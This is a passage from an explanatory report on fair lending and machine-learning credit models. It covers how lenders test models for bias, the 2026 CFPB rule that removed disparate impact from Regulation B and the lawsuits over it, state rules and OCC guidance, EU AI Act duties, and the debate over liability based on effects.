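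Because of that fear, many lenders also keep demographic data, and even test results, away from the people who build the models. One engineer described developers who learned that they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its developers an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can run it, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could infer borrowers' demographics.

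Executives make the final decision, and many will accept almost no loss of performance. One vendor said developers would argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". Another interviewee asked why, if a firm lets a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, the firm can't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

Interviewees said government examiners had more influence on this work than lawsuits did. Examiners inspect lenders routinely, whether or not anyone has complained, while the agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints. However, examinations can encourage lenders to produce paperwork instead of fairer models. Some lenders mainly wanted a record of their search that would satisfy an examiner. One lender often didn't test models that used ordinary credit data because it was confident it could defend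 them as standard practice.

The study included no one from small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their own employers' work too favorably. The study is good evidence of what larger lenders do, but it doesn't measure how much their testing helps borrowers.

The interviews also took place before the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reduced its fair lending oversight. In July 2025 the OCC removed disparate impact from its handbook for examiners, *Fair Lending* (2023). It later deferred all fair lending examinations through January 31, 2026, according to Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*. If the interviewees are right about why lenders test their models, lenders now have less reason to test them.

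### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers both consumer and business credit. It now forbids discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, and against people who receive public assistance or use their rights under consumer credit law. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 also covers mortgages and other housing-related loans. These laws apply to lenders, but not to companies that only sell credit scores.

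Both laws clearly forbid disparate treatment. For disparate impact, courts use a test that shifts the burden of proof. The challenger must first show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and the lender must then show that the practice meets a legitimate business need. If the lender does, the challenger can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would meet the need about as well.

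Two of the lenders described earlier have an adverse impact ratio of 0.625, but they would probably fare differently under the test. The first refuses anyone in groups L and M with a default risk above 10%. It could argue that this limits defaults, but a cutoff of 13% would raise the ratio to 1.0 and earn it more money. The second refuses applicants in groups C and D with a 15% risk. If it also earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default, lending to them would lose an average of $50 per loan, so a challenger would have trouble finding an alternative that served the lender as well.

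A lender that denies credit or charges a higher rate must also give the main reasons specifically and accurately, even if it uses machine learning (FinRegLab, 2026). With a simple scorecard, it can list the features that lowered the applicant's score the most. This is harder with more flexible models because features can interact. Suppose heavy debt alone adds two percentage points to an applicant's risk, a short credit history alone adds two, and both together add ten. Whichever feature the lender counts last appears to add eight. A widely used method called SHAP averages over the possible orders and assigns five points to each feature. FinRegLab, a research organization, advises lenders to check that such methods are reliable for the model they are using.

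These reasons won't reveal a disparity between groups, because each applicant sees only their own case.

### The rule that removed disparate impact

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. From 1977 it recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on April 22, 2026, a year after an executive order directed agencies to stop using disparate impact. The rule took effect on July 21. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favor or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

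In the earlier shopping app example, the model charged people without the app more, and most of them were men. A lender that added this feature in order to charge men more would still violate the regulation, but one that added it only because it improved predictions would not, even though the same people would pay more in both cases.

Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports the CFPB's argument that the Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not allow claims based on effects, known as disparate impact claims. The agency accepts that people had relied on the old interpretation but considers it more important for the regulation to match the statute. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, partly because that law's wording refers to the consequences of actions as well as people's state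 of mind.

In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disputes the CFPB's interpretation. It points out that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and argues that the Supreme Court treated similar language as covering effects in a 1971 employment case. Reports from both houses of Congress also said that the effects test should apply to credit, and regulators of both parties agreed for decades. The old regulation relied on these reports, which are strong evidence of what Congress wanted but may not persuade judges who look mainly at a statute's text.

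The rule doesn't settle what the Act means, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. NCLC, which published that announcement, is one of the groups representing them. An earlier suit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, in federal court in Washington, also argues that the CFPB did not adequately answer the more than 60,000 comments it received.

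The October suit challenges two other changes. One narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The other stops for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which serve disadvantaged groups. These programs had been one of the few legal ways for a lender to use race or sex to expand access to credit.

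The rule left the duty to give reasons unchanged. But Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that advocates stricter financial regulation, opposes a campaign to rescind the CFPB's guidance on how that duty applies to AI.

### State law and guidance for bank examiners

Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, although in January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation. For personal loans, car loans and credit cards, they may have to rely on state law unless a court rejects the CFPB's interpretation.

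New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule on December 15, 2025, covering home lending among other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. In its complaint, described in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the association alleges that the rule lets challengers rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't require them to show that a gap is large or statistically significant. The group also alleges that in housing cases the rule makes the lender prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

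If the complaint describes the rule accurately, the lack of a statistical threshold is a weakness. Suppose a lender gives every applicant a 65% chance of approval and receives 20 applications from each of two groups. By chance alone, a given group will get at least four fewer approvals than the other about one time in eight. Census figures can also mislead, because they describe a population that may differ greatly from the people who apply.

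The association argues that lenders' safest response would be to consider race when they approve loans, which federal law forbids. It claims the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and conflicts with federal law. No judge had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported in early September.

Federal bank examiners have new guidance on AI, but it contains little about discrimination. On November 4, 2026, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for assessing how banks use "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI, in areas that include credit decisions. Examiners are to pay more attention to systems that could do more harm if they fail and to those that act with less human oversight. The framework mainly covers generative AI and AI agents, while separate guidance on model risk covers conventional credit models.

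Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards. The framework reminds examiners that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, and that complex systems can make it harder to explain a decision or detect a violation. It also says banks may consider whether their data are representative.

According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), Better Markets complains that the framework doesn't address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. It also objects that the framework leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. The first complaint seems slightly overstated, since the framework mentions the difficulty of explaining outcomes and banks must give reasons anyway. But a bank could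 follow every suggestion Morrison Foerster describes without comparing approval rates or errors between groups. Better Markets also wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

### Credit scoring under EU law

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Alcarva lists the resulting duties, which cover data quality, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and managing risks throughout a model's life. The version adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as credit scoring until December 2, 2027 at the latest. The duties bind lenders from the original date unless lawmakers adopted the delay in time.

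The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems govern how companies build, check and use a model, but set no maximum gap in approval rates between groups. A lender could therefore document its model thoroughly and still approve groups at very different rates, though the documents would help a regulator find the cause. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people and supports their right to meaningful information about how such decisions work.

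In the *Test-Achats* case, the EU's top court barred insurers from using sex to set premiums, even though sex can help predict claims. US laws that stop lenders from considering sex when they set interest rates reflect the same view of fairness, that a trait's usefulness for prediction doesn't by itself justify using it.

### Whether effects without intent should be illegal

The best argument for liability based on effects is that a model can do avoidable harm without anyone intending it. The manager who chose a 10% cutoff because it was a round number had no prejudice against group M, but 40 people who would have been profitable customers on average were still refused loans. Under a rule based on intent, they have no claim and the manager has no reason to check for such harm. The rule may even discourage checking. One lawyer interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said that testing when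 the law doesn't require it could create legal risk for a lender, presumably because the results would show that the lender knew about a disparity.

Opponents argue that large gaps also arise at lenders that apply the same standard to everyone. The lender that assessed groups C and D accurately might win in court, but it would still have to pay for its defense. It could avoid the risk of a lawsuit by quietly adjusting its approvals by race. In the reject-option example, equal approval rates cost the lender $2,100, much less than a lawsuit would. The mortgage bankers' warning about racial balancing is therefore plausible.

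The strength of this incentive depends on the details of the test. If challengers must show a significant gap among the lender's own applicants and then identify a workable alternative, a lender can protect itself by searching for a fairer model that doesn't use race to make decisions. If the lender must prove that no alternative exists, searching offers less protection because nobody can test every possible model, so balancing approvals by race becomes more tempting.

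Liability for effects also works poorly when the only effective correction is illegal. The online lender that Coots and colleagues studied could not legally have taken borrowers' sex into account to stop overcharging women. Unless it could find other features that captured the difference in risk, holding it liable would penalize it for a gap it could not legally close.
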